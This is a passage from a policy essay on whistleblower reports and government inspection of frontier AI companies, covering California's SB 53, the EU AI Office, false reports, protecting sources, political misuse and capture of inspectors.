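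If the framework did promise the test, skipping it would violate SB 53, so California's general whistleblower law would probably protect the engineer even if SB 53's own protections did not. The attorney general could subpoena the test records and prove the violation without access to the model, but he would still not know whether the model was dangerous. He could ask CAISI to run the missing test, but CAISI would need the company's consent.

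In Europe, whether a warning can lead to an inspection depends almost entirely on whether the AI Act covers the model. If it does, the AI Office can obtain the records and then the model, and it is the only body in either place that could complete the inspection under its own legal powers. If the company keeps the model in-house and a court accepts that the research exemption applies, the case ends at triage.

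Legislators could remove most of these obstacles by requiring specified tests before extensive internal use, protecting any worker who reports that a company skipped one, and letting an agency freeze a checkpoint and have qualified testers run it. The last power matters most when the company never ran the test, because then there are no results to subpoena.

### False and malicious reports

A competitor could invent a danger, or an employee facing dismissal could make an accusation to claim protection. Rewards would add a financial motive. Even honest insiders will often be wrong or unable to prove their case. The NRC's experience suggests that an office should expect to confirm well under half of the warnings it receives.

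Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they lead to penalties. If false accusations often lead to fines, a company has less reason to obey the law, because it can expect to be fined either way. An office can therefore tolerate many false reports as long as it checks each one before punishing anyone. Paying rewards only for claims it confirms independently would also discourage people from making up reports.

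A preservation order and a request for a test report take little time, but a hundred baseless requests would still distract both the company and the inspectors. The office could prioritize reports that name a document or checkpoint, without completely ignoring vague ones.

### Exposing the source

The more precisely an inspector asks for something, the more the company can learn about who talked. If only four people had opened the engineer's test report, an inspector who asked for it by name would give the company four suspects. The company could then search those four people's messages with a tool like the one OpenAI reportedly built to trace leaks.

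The NRC has a similar problem at small sites. It doesn't publish allegation figures for most users of radioactive materials, because they have so few workers that the company might guess who complained.

An AI inspector could hide the request among others, as in the example, by asking for a year of test records instead of one report. Random inspections would also help. If an office made two random inspections for every one that followed a warning, and the company could not tell them apart, there would be only a one-in-three chance that any given visit followed a warning. This would triple the number of visits, so it would work best for short checks of records. It can't fully protect the only person who knows a fact, and the office should tell that person so before it acts.

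### Political misuse

Officials could use a warning as a pretext to punish a company that had criticised the government, or ignore a warning about a company they favoured. This is a realistic concern in the United States, where the federal government has been in open conflict with Anthropic.

An inspection power can include some protection against this. The law could require the office to record its reasons before each inspection and to get a judge's approval before suspending a model. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement actions. Separating inspectors from the officials who impose penalties would have a similar effect, but it would also slow an emergency response.

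Publishing the number of warnings and inspections for each company would make selective treatment easier to notice. The NRC already does this for individual nuclear plants, including some with fewer than 800 workers. The largest frontier developers employ more people than that, so annual totals would reveal little about any one source.

### Capture of the inspectors

Inspectors who spend years at one company may come to see its problems as its managers do, or hope to work there later. The nuclear industry has not fully solved this after decades of experience. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) lists an investigation into inconsistent guidance on resident inspectors' tours of duty and objectivity.

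Moving inspectors between companies would limit these attachments, and a ban on joining a company soon after inspecting it would reduce the temptation. Both measures have drawbacks in AI, where few people have the skills to do inspections and a frontier developer can pay far more than a government. An inspector who moves every year may never learn how any one company's systems work, and strict limits on later employment could deter good applicants.

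Inspectors can become too trusting without being captured. The SEC's inspector general found no evidence that staff who examined Madoff had improper connections to him that influenced their work. But Madoff was a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, and the staff questioning him knew much less about trading than he did. AI inspectors will often know less than the people they question, and rotating them would not help. They would need colleagues who can repeat the company's tests and a rule requiring inspectors to check important answers against independent evidence.
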